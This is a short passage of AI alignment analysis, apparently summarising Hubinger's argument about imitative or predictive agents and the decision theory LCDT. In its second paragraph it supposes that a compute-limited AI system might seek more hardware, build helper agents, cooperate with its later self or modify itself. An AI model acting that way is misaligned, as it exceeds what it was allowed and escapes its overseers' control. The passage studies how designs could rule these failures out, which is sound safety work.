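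Hubinger's distinction is sound for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power and a correct description of the target, because it can calculate the best output directly and gains nothing from influencing the world. But the output's safety still depends on the target, and an answer that describes a dangerous plan is still dangerous if people carry out the plan.

A real system would also have to work out the answer with limited computing power, so it might seek more hardware or build helpers to improve its imitation. Hubinger accepts that a design has to rule this out, along with cooperation across time and self-modification, and he cites the decision theory LCDT as proof that this is possible. An LCDT agent acts as if its decision couldn't influence the decisions of any other agent, including its own later self, so it sees no benefit in building a helper or making a deal. LCDT requires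 a precise definition of "agent", since the restriction wouldn't cover a helper that fell outside the definition. Hubinger considers this definition complicated enough that he expects the eventual solution to look different.
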